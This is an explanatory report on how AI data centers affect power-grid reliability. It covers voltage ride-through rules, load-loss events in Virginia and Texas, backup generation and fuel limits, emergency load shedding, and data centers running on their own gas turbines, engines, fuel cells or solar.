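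Power plants also help hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current that sustains electric and magnetic fields and does no useful work. In July 2026, one plant near the data centers absorbed up to 266 megavars (the unit of reactive power) and another farther away absorbed up to 150, according to preliminary findings that Dominion released alongside Wharton's presentation. Each plant can absorb only a limited amount, and its own protection disconnects it if the voltage gets too high. The grid then loses that plant's absorption, so the voltage rises further and may cause the next plant to disconnect. As plants disconnect, the original surplus of power can turn into a shortage.

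A cascade of this kind blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025. A factual report published that October by an expert panel of ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes the sequence. Voltage rose in Spain and plants began to disconnect. More than 2,000 MW of generation disconnected within about 20 seconds, and each loss pushed the voltage higher. Frequency then fell, automatic load shedding could not stop the fall, and the peninsula separated from the rest of the European grid. Load shedding is a poor remedy here because disconnecting customers raises the voltage further.

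The Spanish government's inquiry, published in June 2025, found that the grid had too little capacity to control voltage that day. Some plants absorbed less reactive power than they should have, and some appear to have disconnected too early.

The Iberian blackout showed that high voltage can bring down a large modern grid in seconds, although data centers did not cause it and it did not begin with a sudden loss of load. A similar process began in Virginia in 2026, when lost load raised the voltage and the high voltage caused more load to disconnect. But the power plants there stayed connected and the process stopped. None of the data-center events has led to a cascade of power plants disconnecting.

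Lost load can also overload lines. If a large customer near a group of power plants disappears, the plants' output has to travel farther to reach other customers. ESIG's *Engaging with Large Loads* reports that ERCOT has lowered the normal limits on some groups of lines to leave room for this extra flow. The lower limits sometimes force power plants behind those lines to produce less, so sensitive data centers can restrict generation even when nothing goes wrong.

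### Was July 2026 a near miss?

In August, PJM reported that the grid "did not experience significant reliability impacts" during the event. In November, PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026) called the scale and speed of the event's load transfers "serious threats to the reliability and safety of the grid."

Both statements can be true, because the August one describes what happened and the November one describes what could have happened. In August, PJM was telling its members how operators had handled the event, but by November it was asking FERC to approve new obligations for data centers, which gave it a reason to stress the danger.

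The frequency record supports the calmer statement, because the rise of 0.092 hertz was small and PJM recovered in less than a third of the time allowed. The voltage record is more worrying, because a first loss of 2,970 MW led to a second more than a third as large. PJM's announcement does not include how much higher the voltage could have gone before power plants tripped. It's fair to call the event a warning, but without that number there isn't enough evidence to call it a near miss.

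### Rules that keep data centers connected

Grid operators could try to keep data centers connected during voltage dips with their own equipment. In *Reducing Data-Center Load Transfers with Ride-Through-Aware Voltage Control*, Lu and Weng (2026) simulated devices that inject reactive power during a dip, prioritizing the data centers closest to disconnecting. On a standard 14-node test grid, their method cut the average disconnection rate by 44.8 percent and the loss of demand by 27.4 percent, compared with the best alternative. They also tested it on systems with 39 and 140 nodes. A 14-node model is far simpler than Northern Virginia's grid, so these percentages are evidence that the method can help, but not a forecast of how much it would help there.

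ERCOT's studies of its own grid favor changing the data centers. Bigbee reports that new transmission equipment cannot fully remove the risk, and an October 2025 update from ERCOT found better ride-through "far more effective." Regulators are now moving in that direction, at different speeds:

| Rule | Which sites | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT ride-through rule | Mostly new sites | In force since August 1, 2026 |
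| PJM ride-through proposal | New and existing sites of 50 MW or more | Before FERC since November 16; proposed start January 16, 2027 |
| NERC standards, first phase | Sites of 50 MW or more | Before FERC; no minimum ride-through |
| NERC standards, later phase | Large computing sites | Expected in 2027, with minimum ride-through |
| Irish grid code change MPID345 | Data centers and similar large users | Still a proposal in August 2026, the latest status reported |

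The Texas rule, set out in ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026), is the model for many of the others. It requires a site to stay connected for at least 2 seconds if voltage falls to between 80 and 90 percent of normal, 0.5 seconds between 50 and 80 percent, 0.25 seconds between 35 and 50 percent, and 0.15 seconds below 35 percent. The site may cut its consumption during a deep dip, but it must return to 90 percent of its earlier level within 2 seconds of the voltage recovering. If it switches to its own supply during the dip, it has 0.5 seconds to return.

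PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (September 2026) has nearly the same voltage limits. The longest dip in July 2024 lasted 0.066 seconds, so a data center that met either standard would have stayed on the grid through every dip.

Both texts also bar a site from disconnecting from the grid solely because it has counted several voltage dips, if it could have ridden through each of them. Where the equipment makes disconnecting based on a count unavoidable, the site must withstand at least six dips in 90 seconds. That is enough to cover the reclosing sequences of 2024 and 2026, which each produced six faults in just over 80 seconds.

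ERCOT tested the idea before adopting it. In *Status Update*, Kang (2025) simulated more than 30 critical faults, and every site with the proposed capability stayed connected. Kang also tested how far voltage should fall before a site may briefly stop drawing power. When sites paused at 80 percent of normal voltage, one severe fault made 7,251 MW pause at once, compared with 3,100 MW at 50 percent and 1,750 MW at 20 percent. The swing in frequency was also worse at 80 percent. Because a site can contribute to a disturbance even if it returns almost immediately, newer sites are expected under the rule to keep drawing some power in moderate dips.

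Physics limits how deep a voltage dip regulators can require a data center to ride through at full power. *Voltage Ride-Through in Large Loads* (Norouzi and Morel, 2026) shows that the power reaching a site through its transformer cannot exceed the grid voltage times the site's voltage, divided by the transformer's reactance (its opposition to alternating current). With these quantities expressed as fractions of a reference value, a site with a load of 0.9, a reactance of 0.2 and a normal voltage of 1 needs a grid voltage of at least 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, or 18 percent of normal. Below that, no amount of reactive power can keep the site fully supplied from the grid. The practical limit is higher, because the equipment can carry only so much current. Norouzi and Morel both work for Lancium, a data-center developer with an interest in achievable rules, but the limit follows from standard equations.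 It is therefore sensible to let sites reduce their consumption during deep dips.

Better ride-through may also allow a grid to serve more data centers. Ren, Sun and Teng (2026), in *Hosting Capacity Assessment of Data Centers with Voltage Ride-Through Capability*, simulated faults on a 118-node test system and found that ordinary planning methods, which ignore what happens during a fault, overestimated how much data-center load the system could take. Giving the UPS equipment more spare capacity allowed the system to take more load, though still less than the ordinary methods had estimated.

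The main weakness of the Texas rule is that it exempts older sites, which leaves sensitive equipment on the grid. The exemption protects companies that had already designed their sites. It covers sites that were running, or had approval to start, by November 14, 2025, and many that had completed their studies, contracts and payments by then. A site loses the exemption if it makes a large enough change. Industrial customers argued that ERCOT had no authority over them, and the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, wanted a later cutoff. Bigbee answered that ERCOT's legal duty to keep the grid reliable covers any source of risk.

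PJM's proposal is stricter because it sets a one-year deadline for existing sites. If FERC approves the proposed dates, the data centers that stopped drawing power in July 2026 will have until January 2028 to comply.

National rules are further behind. In May 2026 NERC issued its highest level of alert for the third time in its history, with seven essential actions for the industry (Climate Solutions Law, *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments*, 2026). In July FERC (2026) ordered NERC to file enforceable standards by the end of the year. Industry voters approved them in October (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026), and NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

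This first phase covers connection requirements and the data planners need for their models. Wharton's presentation puts minimum ride-through in a later phase, expected in 2027. According to Henry, a draft NERC white paper recommends the Texas rule as the starting point for that minimum.

Ireland's proposal is the strictest on recovery time. Owens reports that a data center could switch to backup power during a voltage dip, but would generally have to restore 90 percent of its demand within half a second of the voltage recovering. The proposal also covers the rate of frequency change a site must tolerate, which matters more on a small grid.

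### How a physical strike would differ

A strike that destroyed one campus would usually remove less load than the accidents in Virginia did. Based on the responses in the table, losing all 1,240 MW of the New Carlisle campus, the largest AI site in PJM, would raise the frequency of the Eastern Interconnection by 0.03 to 0.04 hertz. Losing a 1,000 MW campus in Texas would raise the frequency there by about 0.15 hertz, less than the 2022 event did. Losing a single campus should therefore not bring down either grid if nothing else fails.

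The load would not come back, but operators can reduce generation and adjust voltage within minutes, then run the grid without that customer for as long as necessary. They would also avoid the sudden return of a large block of load, which NERC identifies as a separate risk.

Damage to the surrounding grid is much more serious than a sudden drop in demand. In Virginia only one line failed, and protection systems cleared every fault in two or three cycles. An explosion or fire could damage several pieces of equipment at once, including the breakers that isolate faults.

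The Texas event of December 2022 was accidental, but it gives some idea of the effect. A breaker failed, one fault lasted 19 cycles (almost a third of a second), and hundreds of loads of many kinds reduced their consumption. PJM's proposed standard would require data centers to stay connected for only a quarter of a second when voltage falls below half of normal, so even a data center that meets it may disconnect if voltage stays that low for as long as the Texas fault lasted.

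The voltage dip from such a fault could also make undamaged data centers nearby switch to backup power, so the grid would lose their load as well as the damaged site's. ERCOT has begun to plan for such accidents. In Cheng's preliminary method, if a fault directly disconnects a site of less than 1,000 MW that could otherwise have ridden through, ERCOT subtracts that site's load from the 3,200 MW limit. Losing an 800 MW campus this way would leave room for 2,400 MW of other losses, about 600 MW less than was lost in the first wave in Virginia.

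## If the shared grid is damaged, who loses power first, the data center or the city?

When a shared substation fails, nearby homes usually lose power first, because few homes have backup power and nearly all data centers do. A data center can typically run for 16 hours to a little over three days on the fuel it stores, and longer if tankers keep delivering more.

New rules reverse this order when a whole region is short of electricity. Texas law and federal emergency orders now give grid operators ways to move data centers off the grid before homes lose power. These rules help less when a transformer is destroyed, because disconnecting a data center cannot restore power to a house whose only supply route has failed.

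### From the campus's own transformers to regional lines

The transformers, batteries, generators and internal cables at the last stage of a large campus's power supply normally serve only that campus, so homes keep their power if one of them fails.

Equipment at the connection point protects nearby customers from faults inside the campus. ERCOT requires a switch there that operators can open remotely to isolate the site, according to Zahedi and colleagues. Ameren requires at least a ring bus, a loop of circuit breakers that lets the utility isolate one faulty section while the others keep working. The California utility PG&E does not let new customers connect partway along a line of 100,000 volts or more, so they must connect at a substation, which other customers may also use.

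*Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by the state legislature's audit commission, JLARC, distinguishes three types of transmission line beyond the connection point. Short extension lines carry power from a main line to a single distribution point, and utilities sometimes build them for one or a few data centers. Regional lines move power between distribution points, and backbone lines bring it into the region. JLARC made this distinction to work out who might pay for unused lines, but it also helps show who would lose power if a line were damaged.

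The table below shows roughly how the number of affected homes grows. JLARC takes 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month as typical household use, an average of about 1.4 kilowatts. Demand is much higher on a hot afternoon, so the table uses an illustrative load of 4 kilowatts per home.

| What fails | Who uses it | Homes that lose power |
|---|---|---|
| Campus transformers and cables | The campus | None |
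| Short extension line | One or a few large customers | Usually none |
| Substation with 60 MW of household load | The campus and nearby districts | About 15,000 |
| All regional lines into an area with 1,000 MW of household load | Many substations | About 250,000 |
| All backbone lines into a region with 5,000 MW of household load | Several cities | About 1.25 million |

The cases in the last two rows require several failures at once. Planners design the transmission grid to keep serving everyone after it loses any single line, and the Virginia fault of July 2026 took out a 230,000-volt line without causing a widespread blackout. A shared substation is therefore the most likely place for one accident to cut off a data center and thousands of homes together.

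A cluster of data centers spread over many substations, like the one in Northern Virginia, is less vulnerable to the loss of one substation than a single campus is. A 1,000 MW campus depends on fewer pieces of equipment, but it is large enough to justify its own substations, so fewer homes would lose power if one of them failed.

### Batteries, generators and fuel

Diesel generators normally take over from the batteries within a minute and then power the whole site. *Enhancing Data Center Low-Voltage Ride-Through* (Xie, Cui and Wierman, 2025) explains that the cooling system can use less power before they do, because the servers, the building and any tanks of chilled water take time to warm up.

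Stored fuel then limits how long a data center can run on its backup generators. *Air Quality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions Assessment of Data Centers in Texas* (2025) gives a common range of 10,000 to 50,000 liters of stored diesel per generator. It also estimates that a 2.5 MW generator burns about 50,000 liters in 100 hours of testing. At that rate, about 500 liters an hour, the stored fuel would last 20 to 100 hours.

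A 2.5 MW generator running at full power would probably burn more than 500 liters of diesel an hour. A liter contains about 10 kilowatt-hours of energy, so 500 liters an hour would be enough only if the generator turned half of that energy into electricity. Large diesel generators convert about 40 percent, which implies 625 liters an hour and 16 to 80 hours of running time.

Keeping a large campus refueled would be difficult. With generators running at 40 percent efficiency, a 1,000 MW campus would burn about 6 million liters of fuel a day. A large road tanker carries about 34,000 liters, so the campus would need a delivery roughly every eight minutes. If the data centers in Dominion's two largest load pockets ran at their combined maximum of 6,434 MW, they would need more than 1,100 tanker loads a day.

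Suppliers might be able to deliver enough diesel for one moderately sized data center during a local outage. In a regional blackout, hospitals, waterworks and phone companies would want diesel too, and fuel depots would need backup power to pump it.

Air-quality permits also limit how long backup generators can run, typically to 200 to 500 hours a year depending on the region, according to *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026). That is about 8 to 21 days of continuous use.

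### How much backup do data centers have?

Northern Virginia has permits for far more backup generation than its data centers could use at once. By September 2025, state regulators had approved 5,447 data-center generators in Loudoun County, totaling more than 13.6 GW, according to the news site The BayNet. That is more than three times the maximum load of Dominion's Loudoun pocket. Companies install spares in case some generators fail to start, and they may not have built all the permitted ones yet.

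Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Weigh Expanded Use of Data Center’s Polluting Generators* reports about 9,000 generators in Virginia, about 4,700 of them in Loudoun County. But the Virginia Conservation Network (2026), an environmental advocacy group, cites state records of permits for more than 13,000. If those average 2.5 MW each, as Loudoun's do, their combined capacity is more than 32 GW, well above the record load of Dominion's whole zone.

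These generators have rarely had to run through long outages. Most operators told JLARC that each site had no more than two minor outages in two years, nearly all lasting only a few hours. *Health-Informed Computing* (2024) reports that Virginia's data centers ran their generators mainly for maintenance in 2023, often for 10 to 20 hours. The July 2026 event tested the switch to backup power on a large scale, but for no more than half an hour.

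AI training campuses may have less backup power than cloud sites. A training run regularly saves its progress, so a power cut sets it back by the work since the last save and the time needed to restart, whereas a payment system has to keep running. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that reliable grid power had let it leave out generators and backup batteries for the AI chips at one new campus. If the grid failed there, the chips would lose power at the same time as nearby homes.

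This is only one company's design. xAI, by contrast, kept on-site generators as backup at its first Memphis campus, and there isn't enough evidence to say which approach is more common.

### Homes go dark while the servers run

Suppose a fire destroys the transformers at a substation that supplies a 100 MW data center and 15,000 homes. The data center has 40 generators of 2.5 MW, each with 30,000 liters of diesel. At full load they burn 25,000 liters an hour between them, so the fuel lasts 48 hours. The repair times in this example are invented, but the steps are realistic:

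| Time after the fire | The 15,000 homes | The data center |
|---|---|---|
| First second | All lose power | Batteries power the servers |
| 1 minute | All still dark | Generators carry the full load |
| 6 hours | The utility restores 5,000 homes through neighboring substations | One eighth of the fuel is gone |
| 24 hours | 10,000 homes still dark | Half the fuel is gone, and the site needs about 18 tanker loads a day |
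| 48 hours | A mobile transformer restores the rest | The servers stop unless tankers have arrived |
| Following weeks | All have power | The site stays on diesel or shuts down until the utility has capacity for it |

The homes are worse off for the first two days. After that, the data center is harder to reconnect, because temporary equipment that can carry 60 MW for the homes may not be able to carry another 100 MW for the data center.

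The data center's side of this timeline resembles a real accident in summer 2025, when a fire at a Loudoun County substation forced the data centers the substation served to run on backup power for "several days," according to the state regulator quoted by The BayNet.

People living nearby would also breathe the generators' exhaust. *Health-Informed Computing* considers a long regional outage in which Northern Virginia's data-center generators emit as much as their permits allow. Their emissions of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs, could exceed half of what the region emits from all sources in a year. This is an upper bound, and actual emissions in 2023 were about 7 percent of the permitted amount.

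### Why an ordinary rolling blackout can miss a data center

In a shortage, unlike when a substation breaks, the supply routes still work. But the grid operator has too little electricity for everyone and has to choose whom to disconnect.

Utilities usually shed load by switching off neighborhood distribution lines in turn. They try to spare lines that serve hospitals, emergency services and waterworks, and homes on those lines often keep their power too. A data center that takes power directly from the transmission grid isn't on a neighborhood line, so a rolling blackout will miss it unless the utility has a separate way to disconnect it.

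Some utilities have rules for disconnecting large customers in emergencies when grid frequency falls. Dominion requires large customers to install equipment that can disconnect them automatically, according to Zahedi and colleagues. Southern Company may include large customers in its load-shedding schemes. Ameren sometimes lets a new site connect without the equipment but can require it later.

### Texas can curtail new data centers

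Texas went further with the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025), which requires utilities to prepare a way to cut the load of customers on the transmission grid during load shedding, and to install any necessary equipment before those customers connect. It covers customers connected after December 31, 2025, except critical industrial sites and critical gas facilities. Utilities will therefore be able to cut off a new data center during load shedding, but the law does not explicitly require them to cut off data centers before homes.

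A second provision can take effect before homes lose power. Once ERCOT has used all its available market services except those that steady the frequency, it can tell utilities to order large customers to run their backup generators or reduce their load. The provision applies to new or expanded sites above 75 MW whose backup can supply at least half of their demand.

An AI campus with little or no backup power falls outside that second provision, although its utility could still cut its load during load shedding. The campus could therefore stay on the grid slightly longer than a cloud site that has generators, even though the cloud site could leave the grid without stopping its servers. This is an odd incentive because it weakens the case for installing generators.

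Generators cannot legally exceed their emissions limits, so a site that had used up its permitted hours would presumably have to reduce its load instead.

ERCOT must also set up a service that pays sites of at least 75 MW to reduce demand in an emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice. That works for a heat wave or winter storm that forecasters see coming, but it would be too slow if equipment suddenly failed. (The law has separate rules under which some co-located power plants must make their output available to the public grid.)

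### Federal orders in 2026

Elsewhere in the country, temporary federal orders have brought about the reversal. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order almost any temporary change to the power system in an emergency. In January 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told grid operators he would use this authority to get customers' backup generators running.

Seven grid operators requested and received such orders around Winter Storm Fern that month, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026). Two of the orders went to PJM and the utility Duke Energy, as the Department of Energy announced in *Secretary Wright issues two emergency orders to stabilize the grid* (2026). Seven more orders followed during the summer.

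PJM requested an order from the Department of Energy in mid-May, when it expected to have less than 5,800 MW in reserve during the peak on May 18. *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) allowed PJM to move data centers and other large customers to backup power for three days. PJM could do this only during a level 3 energy emergency, the stage at which utilities disconnect ordinary customers, or as a last resort before one. PJM said in its request that the purpose was to avoid outages for homes.

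The order exempted generators at hospitals, 911 call centers, water plants and gas facilities. Data centers would therefore leave the grid first in a shortage. Homes would lose power next, and hospitals would normally keep their supply.

If half of PJM's roughly 10 GW of large computing load had moved to backup generators in May, the expected reserve would have grown from about 5,800 MW to about 10,800 MW. PJM would need to move the sites in stages to avoid a sudden loss of load like the one in July.

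It is less clear how well the orders work in practice. According to the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-33A* (2026), conditions on the evening of July 2 "nearly compelled" PJM to use its authority, which implies that PJM did not use it. The Congressional Research Service could not establish how much generators had run in response to emergencies. Utility Dive reports that during the winter PJM was looking for data centers that had volunteered to switch, so the orders may have partly served to give willing companies legal cover.

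Many backup generators have strict permits, so operators need legal protection to run them more than those permits allow. Virginia allows the most common type to run only in emergencies and for maintenance. An order under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act can override environmental rules for the hours needed to meet an emergency.

A court ruling in September 2026 probably leaves these orders standing. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., struck down an order that had delayed the retirement of a Michigan coal plant. The court ruled that the energy secretary can use this power only for grid risks that need an immediate response. A severe heat wave expected within days fits that description much better than a plant retirement planned years ahead.

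Local opposition could be a bigger obstacle to running backup generators for longer. In 2022, Virginia regulators proposed letting Northern Virginia's data centers run their generators more freely for five months because of expected transmission problems. Homeowners' associations objected, and the data-center industry asked the regulators to withdraw the plan, according to The BayNet.

### When cutting off a data center helps its neighbors

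Moving a data center to backup power frees electricity for homes across the region if the lines can deliver it. It can't restore power to the 15,000 homes in the earlier example while their substation has no working transformer.

Running the data center on its generators could help if the damage were partial. Suppose that substation had two transformers, each able to carry 100 MW, and the fire destroyed only one. The remaining transformer could not carry the full 160 MW on a hot afternoon. But without the data center's load, it could supply all 15,000 homes, and nobody would need to go without power until the diesel ran out.

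This only works if the utility can move the data center's load before the overloaded transformer trips. The remote switches and load-shedding equipment that some utilities already require are therefore useful for local overloads as well as regional shortages.

### Restoration and the wait for new transformers

After major damage, utilities generally start by repairing the transmission lines and substations that everything else depends on. They then restore power to hospitals and other critical services, followed by the repairs that reconnect the most homes. A data center running safely on diesel has a weak claim to early restoration.

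Large data centers also have to reconnect carefully, since a sudden jump in demand could disturb a weakened grid. Dominion requires a plan for reconnecting in stages, according to Zahedi and colleagues, and PG&E requires permission from its control center. An early version of ERCOT's ride-through rule would have made disconnected sites reconnect at staggered times.

Large transformers can take years to replace. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2024 that delivery took 80 to 210 weeks, or about 1.5 to 4 years. Manufacturers build most of them to order, and a design for one substation may not suit another. Waiting times may have changed since 2024, but demand from data centers has continued to grow.

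Most homes would not wait that long after losing one substation, because utilities can reroute power through neighboring lines, bring in a mobile transformer or install a spare. A large data center would have fewer options. Even an 80-week wait is more than 13,000 hours, far longer than typical air permits allow backup generators to run, so the owner would need another grid connection or a new power plant.

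Losing many large transformers at once would be much worse for civilians. The utility could run out of both spare transformers and neighboring lines with room to carry more power. Homes might then face rolling blackouts until new transformers arrived, even if every data center in the area had already disconnected from the grid.

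## Can an AI data center run entirely on its own power plant, and how many do?

An AI data center can run entirely on its own power plant, and a few American ones already do. In Virginia, the developer Vantage has run a site on eight gas turbines since September 2025 because the local utility could not connect it for many years, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. Developers have announced more than 100 such plants, but most have not been built yet, and many of the owners eventually want a grid connection.

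Developers build their own power plants mainly to avoid the wait for a grid connection. That wait can last as long as seven years, according to Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid*, and a finished data center earns nothing until it has power.

### Jobs the grid normally does

A power plant that replaces the grid has to run all year, while a backup generator only has to run until the grid returns. The plant also has to take over several of the grid's functions that customers rarely notice.

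The first is providing inertia to slow changes in frequency. Suppose the rotating machines on a 1,000 MW off-grid site store 4,000 megawatt-seconds of energy, and a pause in AI training cuts the load by 300 MW. The formula in ERCOT's *Inertia* gives an initial frequency rise of 300 × 60 ÷ (2 × 4,000) = 2.25 hertz per second, so the frequency is 1 hertz too high in less than half a second. On the Texas grid, the same pause in the lowest-inertia hour of 2025 would have initially raised the frequency by less than 0.08 hertz per second.

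AI training makes such swings common, because thousands of chips compute together and pause together to exchange results. The COMPASS Research Consortium shows power demand swinging by up to 60 percent between idle and peak in eight servers training one of Meta's Llama models. A whole campus would probably swing by a smaller percentage, since cooling and other work continue during the pauses. But even a much smaller percentage of 1,000 MW is a lot for one plant to follow.

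xAI had this problem at Colossus 1 in Memphis. Holbrook and colleagues report that the load jittered by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. The rhythm did more harm than the size. A turbine and its generator share a long steel shaft, which twists slightly under load and springs back at its own natural frequency. Repeated pushes close to that frequency make the twisting grow, much as well-timed pushes do with a child's swing, and the metal wears out early. xAI responded by installing the first phase of 150 MW of Tesla batteries, which can absorb or release power in a fraction of a second and leave the turbines with a steadier load.

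Batteries are now a normal part of these projects. The chief financial officer of Liberty Energy, which supplies on-site power, said in July 2026 that battery capacity averages half of gas capacity across its data-center clients. Batteries also help operators stay within legal emissions limits. Modern gas turbines meet those limits only above about half of their rated output (about 35 percent with upgrades), so operators can't let them idle whenever the chips pause.

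An off-grid site also has to produce its own fault current, the surge that flows during a short circuit and that circuit breakers use to detect it. Engines and turbines deliver five to ten times their rated current into a short circuit, according to Holbrook and colleagues, but electronics limit batteries, solar panels and fuel cells to about 1.2 to 2 times. A breaker set to open at three times normal current would open immediately on a site with gas engines, but on a site with only batteries and fuel cells it might never open, and the short circuit would continue.

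Engineers can fix this with synchronous condensers, large spinning machines that burn no fuel and provide both inertia and fault current. They also need some "grid-forming" inverters, electronics that set the voltage and frequency themselves instead of following a signal from the grid. This equipment exists, but it adds cost and complexity that a grid customer avoids.

Finally, the site must be able to restart itself after a shutdown, because no neighboring plant can send it power.

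### How many generators does a 1,000 MW site need?

Generators break down and need maintenance, so an off-grid site needs spares. The number of spares depends on the size of each generator and how much downtime the owner will accept.

Holbrook and colleagues put the average availability of the US grid at about 99.93 percent, which means around six hours without power a year. Suppose an off-grid site is designed to match that, each of its generators is out of service 5 percent of the time, and the outages are unrelated.

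With 400 MW turbines, three can carry the load. If the site installs five, it falls short whenever three or more are out at once. The probability of that is about 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or 0.11 percent, plus a little for four or five being out, which gives an availability of 99.88 percent. This is slightly too low, so the site needs a sixth turbine. The same calculation for smaller machines gives very different results:

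| Generator | Needed to carry 1,000 MW | Installed for 99% availability | Installed for 99.93% availability | Capacity at 99.93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.25 MW piston engine | 236 | 258 | 261 | about 1,110 MW |
| 50 MW turbine | 20 | 24 | 26 | 1,300 MW |
| 400 MW turbine | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2,400 MW |

With small engines, the site needs about 11 percent more capacity than its load. With the largest turbines, it needs 140 percent more.

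Losing one small machine also disrupts the supply less. If one of 236 engines stops, the site loses 0.4 percent of its power and can compensate by slowing a few servers. A site with three turbines loses a third of its power at once when one stops, and its batteries have to supply the difference until another turbine starts.

The drawback of small engines is constant maintenance. Holbrook and colleagues cite a Caterpillar schedule with a partial overhaul every 20,000 running hours, or about every two and a half years at 8,000 hours a year. A site with 261 such engines would overhaul two of them every week.

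The table is optimistic because some failures are not independent. A control-system fault or a loss of fuel can stop every engine at once, including the spares. Hot weather also cuts the output of engines and turbines when cooling needs the most power.

Real designs seem to have similar margins. A campus for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, has more than 500 engines of 4.25 MW each, a total of at least 2,125 MW, to supply 1,400 MW of IT power. Cooling and other equipment usually add 20 to 50 percent, which would bring the full load to between 1,680 and 2,100 MW and leave a margin of 1 to 26 percent.

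Some AI companies also accept more downtime. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of Meta's self-built AI data centers have no backup generators and aim for only 99 percent availability, which allows 88 hours without power a year. In the table above, accepting this lower target saves just three engines if the plant uses small engines, but a whole 400 MW turbine if it uses large turbines.

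### Turbines, engines, fuel cells and solar panels

| Technology | Size of one unit | Advantage off-grid | Difficulty off-grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbine | About 400 MW | Inertia and fault current; efficient when paired with a steam turbine | Each spare is huge; long waits for delivery |
| Turbine adapted from a jet engine | 30 to 115 MW | Inertia and fault current; ramps in 5 to 8 minutes | Fast load swings can wear the shaft |
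| Piston engine | 0.5 to 20 MW | Cheap spares; strong fault current | Hundreds of machines to maintain |
| Fuel cell | Small modules | Less air pollution, so permits are often simpler | Little fault current; needs help with load swings |
| Solar panels with batteries | Any size | No fuel | Needs a great deal of land and storage |

Turbines took most of the early orders, but data-center developers had to compete with utilities for them. Holbrook and colleagues find that the first free delivery slots for turbines are now after 2030. Orders have shifted toward piston engines because utilities have much less interest in them. The number of manufacturers with off-grid data-center orders of several hundred megawatts rose from 12 to 22 in a year.

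Fuel cells convert gas into electricity chemically, without burning it. Because they respond slowly to sudden changes in load, Bloom Energy, the main supplier, pairs them with supercapacitors, which store a little energy and release it very quickly. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that Bloom installs about 2 MW of supercapacitors for every 3 MW of fuel cells. At that ratio, Project Jupiter, a planned OpenAI campus in New Mexico with 2,450 MW of fuel cells, would need about 1,600 MW of supercapacitors. This may well work, but the largest existing supercapacitor installation has only 58 MW.

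Solar power with batteries works at a small scale. The developer Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials have run a data center in Sparks, Nevada, since June 2025 on 12 MW of solar panels and 63 megawatt-hours (MWh) of used car batteries. Crusoe reported 99.2 percent availability over seven months, and the site has the grid as backup.

A 1,000 MW version would need at least 4,000 MW of panels if they averaged a quarter of their maximum output over the year. It would also need 14,000 MWh of batteries to run through a 14-hour night, more than 200 times the capacity at Sparks, and even more to run through several cloudy days in a row. This is why nearly all large projects use gas. In early 2026, Cleanview found that gas accounted for about 75 percent of the generating equipment it could identify, and that almost no developer planned to build renewables in the short term, although many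 press releases mentioned them.

### Announcements, orders and running plants

Published figures for on-site power at data centers range from about 3 GW to 189 GW. Most of the gap arises because some figures cover plans, some cover orders, and some cover running machines.

The highest figure comes from Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit that tracks energy projects worldwide. Martos's *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* puts all US gas plants in development at 378 GW. Half of that, 189 GW, would supply data centers directly, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *AI boom makes U.S. top builder of new gas-fired power plants* (2026). BloombergNEF, an energy research company, counts 181 GW of announced gas plants alongside data centers worldwide, including 165 GW in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data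 Centers* (2026).

A November article in MIT Technology Review, summarized in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), gives a lower count of more than 100 planned US plants, totaling over 115 GW, as of October. The article also cites figures from Cleanview, which tracks permits and satellite images, for plants under construction or running.

| What the figure measures | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
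| US gas plants for data centers, proposed or under construction | 189 GW | Oil & Gas Watch |
| US gas plants announced alongside data centers | 165 GW | EconoTimes |
| US behind-the-meter gas plants announced | over 115 GW | Newsroom America |
| Firm equipment orders for AI sites | 75 GW | Holbrook and colleagues |
| US behind-the-meter gas projects under construction | 15.8 GW | Newsroom America |
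| US behind-the-meter gas projects operating | 4.9 GW | Newsroom America |
| US computing capacity with behind-the-meter power by the end of 2026 | about 3 GW | Holbrook and colleagues |

The first three figures all measure plans, and they differ partly because each organization uses a different definition. For example, a plant "alongside" a data center may also sell power to the public, and a narrower count might exclude it. Single projects can also noticeably change the totals. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* reports that Cleanview's count reached 97 GW in August after the addition of one 7.5 GW plant in Texas for Amazon.

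An announcement is weak evidence that a plant will be built. Fermi America describes its Project Matador in Texas as under construction, but Cleanview reported in June that satellite images had shown no noticeable activity for months, because the company had not signed a tenant and could not raise the money. Even a permit is weak evidence, because it can be quick and inexpensive to get. Holbrook and colleagues found that a proposed 560 MW fuel-cell plant in Texas received its air permit 26 days after the application, for a $900 fee.

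A firm order is better evidence that a plant will be built, since the buyer has put money down, but it doesn't guarantee one. Some buyers order turbines without a site, hoping to resell their place in the queue. Others have a site but run into permitting delays. Project Jupiter's developer first applied to burn gas in turbines, then switched to fuel cells after more than 7,000 public comments. New Mexico's Supreme Court paused the new permit application in August 2026.

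An analyst could honestly report very different capacities for the same project. At one Texas campus, the pending air permit covers 5,230 MW of generators, but the gas contract is enough for only about 750 MW of engines, roughly what the developer has ordered.

The two smallest figures in the table measure nearly the same thing. Running 3 GW of IT equipment takes 3.6 to 4.5 GW once cooling is included, and adding 10 to 30 percent for spare generators raises that to between 4 and 5.9 GW. Cleanview's 4.9 GW is near the middle of that range.

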